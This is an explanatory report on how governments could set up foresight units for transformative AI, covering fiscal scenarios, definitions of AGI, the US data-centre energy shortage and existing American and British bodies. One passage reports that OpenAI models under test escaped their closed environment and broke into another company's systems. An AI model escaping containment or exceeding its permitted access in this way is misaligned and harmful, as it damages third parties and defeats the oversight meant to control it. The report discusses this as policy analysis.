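# Government foresight units for transformative AI: their questions, their design and their record

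## What a government foresight unit does, and what transformative AI means

A government foresight unit is a small permanent team, inside or beside government, that studies how the world might change and how the state should prepare. It does not regulate or deliver services. Defence ministries and health departments have kept such teams for decades. Legislators and officials in Britain and the United States, among other countries, now want similar work on transformative AI. The term means artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the economy, security or government on the scale of the industrial revolution.

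Such a unit might be asked who would fund hospitals, schools and pensions if AI took over much of the work people are now paid to do and wages shrank as a share of national income.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the official forecasts for Britain's public finances, modelled a shift of income from wages to profits in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026). In its baseline, wages and salaries stay at 40 per cent of GDP until 2075–76 and taxes stay at about 38 per cent. In the alternative, wages and salaries fall to 20 per cent, profits rise by the same amount, and the economy is the same size. British taxes take on average 46 per cent of wages and salaries but only 27 per cent of profits, so every pound that moves from wages to profits costs the Treasury 19 pence. Moving 20 per cent of GDP therefore costs it 3.8 per cent of GDP a year, more than the 3.5 per cent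 that Britain plans to spend on defence by 2035.

The scenario, which the OBR calls "highly stylised", holds tax rates constant, assumes that the extra profits stay within reach of the British tax system, and leaves out state spending on people who lose their jobs. Its fall in wages is at the upper end of what economists have modelled. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that a large and lasting fall is highly unlikely, because displaced workers tend to find other work. Labour's share of British income has hardly moved since the mid-1980s, even as personal computers and the internet arrived, which supports this view so far. But a much smaller fall could still strain public finances. The Economist calculated, in an article that the Hindustan Times ran as *How the AI boom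 could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch*, that a fall of ten percentage points in labour's share could more than double Italy's budget deficit as a share of GDP. If Italy also chose to replace the lost earnings, it would need another $200 billion a year while its tax revenue fell by $90 billion.

It is hard to find a department whose job is to answer this question. The OBR can measure the gap in the public finances but may not discuss how to close it, because the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* bars it from considering the effect of any policy other than the government's own. The Treasury sets taxes but has no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do. The technology department has some of that knowledge but no say over taxes, and other departments pay the benefits and run the retraining. When Britain launched a unit on AI and work in January 2026, the responsible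 minister named four other departments that would have to contribute, as Civil Service World reported in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*. The Treasury and the technology department jointly run the newer AI Economics Institute (2026), which has public finances on its research list but does not set policy.

These departments also can't divide the problem and work separately, because the right tax depends on the state of the technology. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood model an economy where capital earns a share α of output and labour earns the rest. A labour tax at rate τ then raises τ(1 − α) of output, which shrinks towards zero as α approaches one, however high the rate. While people still account for most consumption, a government can tax consumption instead. If autonomous AI systems later absorb a growing share of resources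 themselves, consumption taxes fail too, and the state has to tax AI capital directly. A tax on computing power suits this later stage but distorts investment in the earlier one. A tax official who chooses a tax without a view on AI may well choose the wrong one, and an AI specialist is unlikely to know how long a new tax takes to set up.

Such gaps can persist even when officials are doing a good deal of planning. In a House of Lords exchange in February 2026, which Westminster Brief published as *AI labour market changes*, a minister said the government was "planning for all possible outcomes". The next speaker worried that nobody seemed to have tested a scenario in which AI displaces workers faster than new jobs appear.

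### Foresight, scanning, forecasts, scenarios and exercises

Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to improve decisions that people make now. A finance ministry does foresight when it works through three paths for wages before committing to a new system for collecting payroll taxes. Britain's Government Office for Science, which brings scientific advice into policy, uses the word a little more narrowly in *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*, to mean the application of particular tools. Its handbook, *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), arranges twelve such tools under three questions: what is changing, what that means, and what to do now, a question that much weak foresight never reaches.

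Horizon scanning is the regular search for early signs of change, including changes that would come after the current parliament ends. For example, an analyst might check every month whether accountancy firms are cutting their graduate intake, and alert the Treasury when several do.

A forecast gives a probability for an event, or a range for a quantity, by a given date. "There is a one-in-five chance that income tax and National Insurance will bring in less than 17 per cent of GDP in 2032" would be a forecast (the OBR expects about 18½ per cent), and anyone could look up the outcome in 2033. The *Toolkit* warns that forecasting models extend past trends and assume that the system will keep working the same way, so they become unreliable over long periods. This is a fair warning about models, but it applies less to a panel's judgement of probabilities, since people can allow for a break in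 the trend.

A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, such as the OBR's world of halved wages. Planners use scenarios to test their plans, not to predict what will happen, but readers often mistake them for forecasts, which confuses the argument. ITIF's objection that wages will probably not collapse would count heavily against a forecast of collapse. It counts for less against a scenario, whose purpose is to find out what would fail if wages did collapse, though it still bears on how much money to spend on preparing. The Government Office for Science declined to estimate likelihoods in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), its current set of five scenarios for British officials. This keeps the exercise open-minded but gives ministers no guidance on which of the five deserves the most attention.

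An exercise is a staged crisis in which officials or experts make decisions as if it were real. Officials from the Treasury and the welfare and technology departments might learn one morning that income tax receipts have fallen short for the third quarter in a row, and have until evening to agree on advice to the prime minister. Exercises come from military and emergency planning. They are good at exposing questions of authority, such as who may suspend a benefit rule, that a writer can gloss over in a written scenario.

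### How a foresight unit differs from its neighbours

Several other kinds of public body work on AI, and ministers sometimes assume that one of them already does this job.

| Kind of body | Task | Powers | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight unit | Study several possible futures and what the state should prepare | None over others; depends on access to decision-makers | Scenarios, early warnings, exercises, lists of gaps |
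| AI safety or security institute | Test AI models and research their risks | Often only the access that developers agree to | Test results, research, technical advice |
| Regulator | Apply rules to firms | Legal: can demand information, impose fines, forbid products | Guidance, licences, penalties |
| Task force | Coordinate or deliver one thing by a deadline | Borrowed from the leader who set it up | A plan or a working programme, after which it closes |
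| Delivery unit | Make departments meet targets the government has already chosen | Backing from the head of government | Progress reports, unblocked projects |
| Outside think tank | Research and argue for policies | None, but free to criticise | Reports, proposals, public argument |

A safety institute is the body most easily confused with a foresight unit, because both employ people who follow AI closely. A safety institute can establish that a model completes a long programming job without help. A foresight unit needs other skills to work out how that would affect payroll taxes or the number of people claiming benefits. The two still depend on each other, and Britain's AI Security Institute helped write the government's 2026 scenarios.

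A task force starts from a goal and looks for the quickest way to reach it, while a foresight unit has to be able to ask whether the goal will still make sense in five years. Officials with a deadline rarely welcome that question. The British prime minister's new AI Taskforce, for example, is to transform public services and unlock growth, with the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce as a model, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Some bodies mix the two types. The US Congress has given mostly foresight tasks to a committee of very senior defence officials that expires at the end of 2027.

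### Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence

The start of this section defines transformative AI by its effects, but researchers who model it usually define it by its abilities. For Korinek and Lockwood, transformative AI means machines, including robots, that can perform essentially all economically valuable work. An AI that doubled economic growth but could not do a plumber's job would not meet that standard, though any finance minister would consider it transformative.

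Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but definitions vary. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which arguably includes physical labour. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by some thirty governments, covers only cognitive tasks but requires all or almost all of them. Google DeepMind defines AGI in levels. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the benchmark and assess AI using a psychological theory of human cognition.

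Negele and colleagues sort the common milestones by the kind of work at which AI must match people: AI research, science that requires no physical work, cognitive work in general, and all work. AI could reach these milestones in that order, years apart. Two experts who define AGI by different milestones can therefore disagree about whether a system is AGI, even if they agree on every fact about it.

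Official texts tend to be less precise. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), a clause of the annual US defence act, requires a committee of defence officials to analyse the technologies that could lead to AGI. It defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI. The legal publication Lawfare noted the omission and gave the common definition, an AI that could automate most job functions that now require human thinking.

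This looseness matters less than one might expect. Tax revenue, for example, depends on how much paid work employers hand to machines, how fast they do it, and where the profits end up. Cheap software that falls short of every definition of AGI could reduce payroll tax revenue if every insurer and law firm bought it, while a system that met all the definitions could leave revenue unchanged for years if firms were slow to adopt it. The Government Office for Science doesn't rely on the label in its scenarios for 2030, which follow three paths: AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, it matches most people at most of them, or it outperforms experts at virtually all. Officials can plan for each of these without deciding what to call it.

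The label matters when a unit reads other people's forecasts, because predicting when AI will match AI researchers is different from predicting when it will do all physical work. It matters even more if a law or contingency plan uses "AGI" as the trigger for action. In both cases, the unit does better to replace the label with a capability an outsider could check, such as AI agents handling a tax inspector's casework for a week without help.

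On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Other experts disputed this within days, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. Whether or not Astra is AGI, it works directly inside ordinary office and design software and can draft a tax return from a wage statement. OpenAI also rated it as the first of its models that could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. Two months earlier, the public had learned that OpenAI models under test had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The Government Office for Science cites figures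 from METR, a research group that measures what AI can do unaided, showing that the software tasks leading models complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

Experts still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Negele and colleagues, whose material stops in November 2025, thought it plausible that AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040 and allowed that it could come earlier. They also report that some people think AGI may already exist, while others think it is decades away. Economists disagree just as widely about the consequences. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to add a total of 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years, while other forecasters expect the economy to grow by well over 10 per cent in each of those years.

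## Deciding whether a unit is needed: the case and the objections

A foresight unit on transformative AI is worth founding only if four claims hold. The first is that AI could bring large changes faster than government can prepare for them. The second is that departments neglect questions that involve several of them or lie beyond the next budget. The third is that a small team can find useful answers to such questions, and the fourth is that ministers make better decisions when they get those answers early. The third claim is the weakest, and the electricity shortage now holding back AI data centres in the United States offers a way to test it.

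### Change may come before government is ready

Most of the public argument is about when transformative AI will arrive, but a government also has to know how long its own preparations take. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. It says governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and design lawful powers. A government that accepts both points can't wait for proof before it starts preparing.

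Suppose a government wants a wage-insurance scheme for people who lose their jobs to AI, and that passing the law and hiring the staff takes 18 months. If work starts at the first clear warning, 6 months before the layoffs begin, the scheme opens 12 months too late. If officials had already drafted the bill, chosen an agency to run the scheme and specified the software, the remaining work would take 5 months, and the scheme would open a month before the layoffs begin.

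Drafting a bill in advance cuts the time needed to pass a law from 18 months to 5. If a change comes with w months' warning, the preparation avoids max(0, 18 − w) − max(0, 5 − w) months of harm. That is 13 months with no warning, 6 with a year's warning, and none once the warning reaches 18 months. With six months' warning it is 12, because the law is ready a month before it is needed. Advance drafting is therefore worth most for changes that arrive suddenly. The 5-month figure is doubtful, because parliament must still pass the bill after officials have drafted it, and can't do so early. If the parliamentary stages alone take nine months, the total can't fall to five.

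People who think AGI is hype, among the best known of whom is the linguist Emily Bender, see no reason to set up a foresight unit. Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness* (2025), a summary of rival opinions that names no one who holds them, gives a milder objection, that AGI is undefined, may never come, and distracts from putting existing AI to use. The missing definition is a small obstacle, since Britain's scenarios for 2030 do without one. The charge of hype is more serious. Bullock (2026) addresses readers who allow even a small chance that advanced AI will come in their lifetime, and doesn't try to persuade those who are certain it won't. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, similarly does not know how AI will develop over the next five years, but he thinks the consequences of AGI would be so great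 that it is prudent to work through the choices in advance.

Some of the loudest critics of AI warnings expect AI to bring enormous change. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as hoaxes, but also wrote that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and might reach 25 per cent of US GDP, according to Tom's Hardware's *President Trump has announced plans for new 'AI Force' and 'AI Czar'*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at zero. A finance minister could agree with both men about the dangers and still need to know how AI would affect payroll taxes.

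### Questions that no department owns

Taxation is one case where the necessary knowledge and powers are in different departments. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute, adds one from national security. Chinese companies copy American models through "distillation", which means training their own models on the American models' answers. US intelligence agencies have the authority to watch and disrupt this copying, but they have no clear motive to do so and little regular contact with the AI companies.

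This is evidence that somebody should have the task, though not necessarily a new unit. The institute itself would give it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests AI models for the US government. Some public bodies also plan for the distant future already. Electricity planners routinely forecast demand 10 or even 25 years ahead because they have to decide now what to build. Neglect seems more likely where nobody has to build anything, as with a tax base that might shrink in the 2030s.

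A finance ministry may reply that think tanks and companies already do this work for free. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that AI governance should rely on private mechanisms at least as much as on laws. Metaverse Post's *AGI Is Here, And The Clock Is Ticking* describes a 13-page OpenAI policy paper on shifting taxes towards capital, taxing automated labour and giving every citizen a share in a public wealth fund. These topics are a fair part of what a foresight unit would study. But OpenAI would itself pay some of those taxes, and a company can stop its work at any time. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous.

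Independent think tanks have no such stake, but they have less information. Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best evidence on how far AI has automated AI research stays inside the companies. Government might get it in confidence. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, as saying that officials are not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies' assurances. A unit that never gets such access has little advantage over a good think tank beyond its knowledge of how departments work. It would do best to use outside technical forecasts and spend its time on what they mean for tax rules, benefit systems and building permits.

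Private governance also needs some public expertise. Winter and Bullock note that Ball's scheme, like a similar one by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, depends on a competent government office to license the private regulators and remove the bad ones.

### The energy shortage as a test

The America First Policy Institute claims that "a small office" tracking the growth of computing power could have foreseen the energy bottleneck years in advance, allowing deregulation to start sooner. It argues that the demand was predictable by 2022 at the latest, and that "straight lines on graphs could have told us the future".

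Its main evidence is a February 2022 study, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, in which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated how much computation, or "compute", was used to train each of 123 milestone AI systems. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. They also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months. The study's main text does not forecast electricity demand. The other work that the institute cites for this claim dates from 2025, when the shortage was already well known.

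There was also more than one straight line to choose from. Sevilla and colleagues list earlier estimates of the trend, which differ enormously when projected a few years ahead.

| Analysis | Doubling time of training compute | Growth over four years if it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, leading models, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 18,000-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, models since 2010 | 6 months | about 250-fold |
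| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models since 2015 | 10 months | about 28-fold |
| Lyzhov, leading models, 2018–2020 | more than 2 years | less than 4-fold |

An analyst would then have had to convert compute into electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) later found that the computation AI supercomputers did per watt grew 1.34-fold each year. If compute doubles every six months, it grows fourfold a year, so a training run of constant length needs about three times as much power each year and about 80 times as much after four years. If compute doubles every ten months, the run needs about nine times as much power after four years. Anyone with the compute data could have done this calculation in an afternoon in 2022, and either result would have been reason enough to contact the power companies.

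The people who studied the trend most closely at the time drew other conclusions from it. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), written for US policymakers at a Georgetown University research centre, calculated that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would cost more than the whole US economy produces by 2026. Lohn and Musser therefore expected growth to slow within two or three years because of cost, the supply of chips, and the difficulty of making thousands of processors work together. They did not list electricity as a constraint, and in an endnote they called AI's energy use minuscule beside that of cryptocurrency. They were right that compute could not keep doubling at that rate. But they advised putting talent ahead of computing power, and an official who followed that advice would have had no reason to think about the electricity grid.

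The institute names Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in machine learning, as a model for its small office. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, a follow-up to the 2022 study, extended the same data decades ahead and gave the most weight to a scenario in which the fast growth lasted about eight more years. That scenario was a better guide to the years that followed than Lohn and Musser's slowdown, but the paper still contained no figure for electricity.

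Electricity forecasters also had a steady trend to extrapolate, and it was flat. US electricity sales rose only 1 per cent in 14 years, from 3,765 terawatt-hours in 2007 to 3,806 in 2021, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. *Global electric demand slowed in 2022*, by Industrial Info Resources, reported that in February 2023 the International Energy Agency expected US demand to grow by only 0.6 per cent a year until 2025. Utilities' own forecasts of growth over five years rose from 2.6 per cent in 2022 to 4.7 per cent in 2023, according to a count by the consultancy Grid Strategies cited in Smyth and Xiao's *Resurgent US electricity demand sparks power grid warnings*. Even in October 2023, S&P Global (2023) published a forecast that US demand would rise from 473 gigawatts to just 482 by 2027, with no large adjustment for AI. The same article quoted a chip company executive who expected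 data centres alone to grow from 19 to 35 gigawatts by 2030.

A month later, the research paper *Exploding AI Power Use* (2023) did roughly what the institute has in mind. It used Nvidia's revenue and a price of $10,000 per chip to estimate how many AI chips the company was selling, and from that the extra growth in power demand on regional grids. A handful of people could therefore do this work with public data, but they did it a year after ChatGPT came out, when Nvidia's sales had already soared.

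American data centres used 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 and more than 200 in 2025, or 4.8 per cent of national demand, according to *AI for AI* (2026). The country's total use has risen by only a little over 4 per cent since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the energy consultant Stephen Bessasparis writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). That is only about half a percentage point a year more than the IEA had expected, so even a perfect forecast of national demand would have given little sign of a crisis. The trouble is local, because fifteen states held 80 per cent of the data-centre load in 2024, according to EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. Developers also wanted new data centres connected within one to two years, while a large gas plant takes about four years and an overhead transmission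 line more than ten. A foresight office would have learned more in 2022 by comparing those lead times than by perfecting its forecast of compute growth.

The shortage might have persisted even then. A gas plant ordered in early 2022 would have opened in 2026, and a new transmission line would still be years from completion.

An early warning can also be wrong. Around 1970, forecasters in the Pacific Northwest assumed that electricity demand would keep growing by 7 per cent a year, as it had for two decades, and predicted severe shortages by the 1980s. The region's public power agency began building five nuclear plants, but the energy shocks of the 1970s slowed the growth in demand. The agency finished only one plant, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. Some households in the region still pay for the reactors through their electricity bills. Today's forecasts may also overestimate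 demand, because developers often apply to several utilities for the same project. When AEP Ohio tightened its conditions for applicants in 2025, its queue fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) recommends that planners separate firm commitments from enquiries and revise their forecasts as each project passes set milestones.

The institute's claim therefore looks stronger in hindsight than it is. The data existed in 2022 and the calculation was easy, but specialists who had the data did not do it, and nothing in the trend showed which projection to trust. A small office could realistically have raised the question, though it could not have told a utility how many power plants to build. It could also have proposed cheap steps that made sense whether or not the boom came, such as a national count of data centres and their power use, which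 the United States still lacks, or deposits from developers who ask for a grid connection.

This also partly answers the objection that nobody can predict AI. Winter and Bullock themselves call governments "terrible" at predicting technology. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers made largely obsolete almost at once. A unit that relied on single forecasts would probably do no better, but much useful preparation doesn't need one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as described, and that officials can work out what government must be able to do across many futures far more reliably than they can rank the risks. Bessasparis similarly advises utilities that if seven of nine scenarios call for a new power plant, building it may be a safe choice, and planners can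 then take precautions against the other two.

### What an early answer is worth

Supporters of a unit often use a break-even calculation. Suppose a unit costs 5 million a year and the possible loss is 10 billion. The unit pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by 0.05 percentage points, for example from 2 per cent to 1.95 per cent, since 0.0005 × 10 billion is 5 million.

Nobody could observe that improvement, because telling a 2 per cent risk from a 1.95 per cent risk would take some 300,000 years of records. The calculation can also justify almost any proposal. If the loss is 1 trillion instead of 10 billion, the required effect shrinks a hundredfold, so the budget goes to whoever assumes the biggest loss. Winter and Bullock take this reasoning very far, writing that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted would still be worth its cost a thousand times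 over, and that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation.

That follows only if the failures do nothing worse than waste the money. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, but their calculation leaves out that risk. Suppose that once every ten years the unit raises a false alarm and the government spends 100 million on an unneeded programme, which is far less than the nuclear plants of the Pacific Northwest cost. This adds 10 million a year to the unit's true cost and triples the break-even point to 0.15 percentage points.

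The calculation is more useful when split into steps that people can argue about. Suppose the loss has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year. In 20 per cent of cases, the unit sees it coming in time when nobody else would have. Ministers act on a quarter of those warnings, and their action works half the time. The unit therefore prevents the loss in 2.5 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5), which lowers the annual risk by 0.05 percentage points. At that level it exactly breaks even, before counting the cost of the action itself. If ministers acted on half the warnings instead of a quarter, the unit would be worth twice its budget with no improvement in its analysis.

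Ministers can also commission a study to put off a decision. This worries people who want a ban or strict licensing of advanced AI now, since preparation looks like delay to them. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock replied to such critics, without naming any, that drastic measures had no realistic chance of becoming law soon and that preparation doesn't stop anyone from campaigning for them. By September, Tom's Hardware reported, the head of the AI company Anthropic was urging the US government to pace the development of AI, with support from executives at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Political limits can shift that quickly, and a government that already has a draft can act when they do, while one that has only scenarios would still be 18 months away.

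### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock's main argument, which doesn't depend on a break-even calculation, is that governments should keep the option to regulate later without having to decide now. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for the time being and build what they would need to regulate well if it became necessary: powers to collect information from AI developers, protection for whistleblowers, testing of models, better security at AI companies, and expert staff. If transformative AI doesn't come, the government will have spent some public money without slowing anyone down much. If it does come, ministers will have choices other than doing nothing or improvising in a panic.

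The burden on companies can be very light. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the US government proposed and later dropped would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI research would do more good than harm, but they still found 23 measures worth taking. They required, among other things, that each measure cost little or bring clear benefits even if the automation of AI research proves unlikely. Their agreement on these preparations, despite their uncertainty about slowing research, is a reason to consider them.

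The weakness of the argument is that waiting closes options too. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma, which *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) applies to the possibility of conscious AI. A new technology is easy to steer, but nobody yet knows where to steer it. By the time people know, companies and households depend on it, and it is harder to change. Georgia, for example, exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax. Such an exemption is harder to withdraw once a county's jobs and budget depend on the data centres than it is to refuse before they arrive. Delaying regulation can therefore be a bigger commitment than it looks, and someone has to examine which decisions will be hard to reverse.

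Most of the measures in the essay need testers, lawyers and security experts, whom a foresight unit would not employ. The unit would work out which options are worth paying for and which events should lead ministers to use them. One reader of Bullock's article called choosing when to use them the harder problem.

### Capture and present harms

Libertarians distrust efforts to build up government's ability to act. Adam Thierer, a well-known advocate of "permissionless innovation", would largely confine government to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock describe the libertarian fear that regulators given new tools may start to see problems that call for them. They admit that they can't rule this out, and rely on oversight by elected politicians. The fear applies less to a foresight unit, which has no power over anyone. But such a unit does influence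 which futures ministers take seriously, which gives interest groups enough reason to want to control it.

Industry could do so simply by supplying the information. The America First Policy Institute wants CAISI to act as a "front door" for AI companies and to receive their confidential views on where AI is heading. Those views would be valuable but may be unreliable. In AEP Ohio's queue, more than half of the demand that developers had registered disappeared once registering it became expensive. A unit that depends on voluntary forecasts needs an independent check on them.

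The unit may also come under the control of one party or school of thought. The institute fears that a future administration would turn CAISI towards diversity policy and wants Congress to forbid this. Yet the institute would also instruct CAISI to help American industry win the AI race, which would commit its analysts to a contested view from the start. Recruitment may have a similar effect, because people who already expect transformative AI soon are the most likely to apply. Mixed staffing and published assumptions should help, and both can be part of the unit's design. A government that won't accept either is probably better off buying its analysis from several outside groups that disagree.

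Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that speculation about powerful future systems draws attention away from people whom AI harms today. The break-even calculation does not resolve their objection, because it compares the unit with spending nothing. The same five million a year could instead pay about a hundred caseworkers, at 50,000 each, to correct wrongful decisions by automated benefit systems.

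Sometimes the same measure can help people now and prepare for the future. Requiring developers to pay for the power they reserve, even if they don't use it, helps protect households from higher bills now and leaves the grid better prepared for a boom or a crash. A unit could start with questions about such measures. Work on a tax base that might shrink in the 2030s does not help someone who wrongly lost a benefit last month, so a minister who funds it should be able to explain why it takes priority over funding caseworkers.

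## Checking what governments already have

Before a minister funds a foresight unit, someone should check whether the government already pays people to do its work. This takes some work because governments keep adding bodies that deal with AI. Between July and November 2026, the American and British governments announced four senior ones: a taskforce for the British prime minister, a Cabinet committee, a task force in the White House and another in the US Justice Department. None has foresight as its main job, though one older body in each country comes closer.

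### How to map the existing bodies

Government bodies are hard to find by name because their names change. Britain's AI Security Institute was the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, now appears as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that President Trump has told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so a search for "AI" will now miss some of the most important bodies.

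It is better to search by task, starting from the document that created each body, which may be a law, a charter or a press release. A body created by law is harder to close than one created by announcement, and the reporting line shows who will have to read its work. Staff and money usually matter more than legal basis or reporting line. A committee of busy officials with no analysts will produce little analysis, however broad its remit. The founder should also note any closing date and compare the body's task with what it has published or decided, because officials under pressure tend to do the urgent part of a task and leave the rest.

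The next step is to ask every body on the list the same concrete question. A good one, drawn from the Office for Budget Responsibility's scenario, is what the state would have to change if wages halved as a share of GDP, and how long each change would take. A body covers the question only if its head can name someone who would spend most of the next month answering it, so a promise to convene a working group is not enough.

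If a body has the right task but no staff, lending it a few analysts is quicker than founding a unit. If it has the analysts but its task is too narrow, a minister can widen the task. A new unit makes sense when no body has the task or the analysts, or when the existing body has a reason to avoid the answer, as a department that promotes AI might.

### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

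The American body whose written task comes closest to foresight is the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee. In section 1535 of the 2026 defence act, the US Congress ordered the defence secretary to establish it by 1 April 2026. The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI. It must also analyse where the technology is heading over several time horizons, how rival states might use it, how it would affect military command, and how people could override it. This is an excellent list for a defence ministry planning for AGI, but it leaves out wages, taxes and schools.

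The law requires the holders of thirteen offices to sit on the committee and lets the secretary add others. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The members include the second-ranking officer of each military service and the department's chief financial officer. Unlike analysts, people of that rank can move money and change doctrine.

The committee has very little time, though. The law requires only one meeting every three months, so the committee may meet just three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. If all thirteen members attend four two-hour meetings, they will spend a combined 104 hours on the subject, which is less than three weeks' work for one full-time analyst.

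Others will therefore have to do the analysis, and Congress gave the committee no staff or money for it. Basumallik and colleagues fear that the members will delegate to subordinates with less power, who may draft a report that satisfies Congress and put off the harder disagreements. They also note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to spur action on software and autonomous systems, and that one or two interested members of Congress could keep this one active. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked the defence secretary for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days.

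Basumallik and colleagues found no public material up to 30 June 2026 showing that the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or that the committee had met. This is only weak evidence that neither happened, because the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either event.

Congress could have avoided this uncertainty about whether the steering committee exists, as it did for another body in the same act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a team that is to set standards for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The team's leaders must brief Congress within 30 days of each major milestone, beginning with the team's creation. The same requirement in section 1535 would have made clear by May 2026 whether the steering committee existed.

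The committee's report must be unclassified, apart from an optional secret annex, and the deputy secretary must publish it. The committee then has eleven months before it expires on 31 December 2027, and it doesn't have to produce anything in that time. That would be a sensible time to give it analysts, because the report should show which questions its members could not answer.

### The Super Intelligence Force

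Trump announced the White House's own body, the Super Intelligence Force, in a social media post on 4 October 2026, without an act of Congress behind it. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. By law, Michael's office also has a seat on the steering committee, so he could easily connect the two bodies.

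The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). By 12 February 2027, it must report on the risks of AI and on what responsibility the federal government should take for the technology (The Straits Times, *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*). The report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

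That remit leaves room for foresight, but the Force has done little of it. At its first meeting it set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. It also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The Department of Labor will handle effects on jobs and the economy. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

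Since then its leaders have mostly dealt with incidents. Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests, and Clayton used the case to argue that companies must answer for what their systems do. He called incident reporting a central priority, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). In November the members discussed how to persuade banks, energy companies and other essential services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

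On 3 December the Force obtained commitments from the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary safety accord in September. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have independent board members review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This is real progress for a group that first met seven weeks earlier. But the reviews are planned for only twelve days before the Force's term ends, so another body will have to check them unless Trump extends the term.

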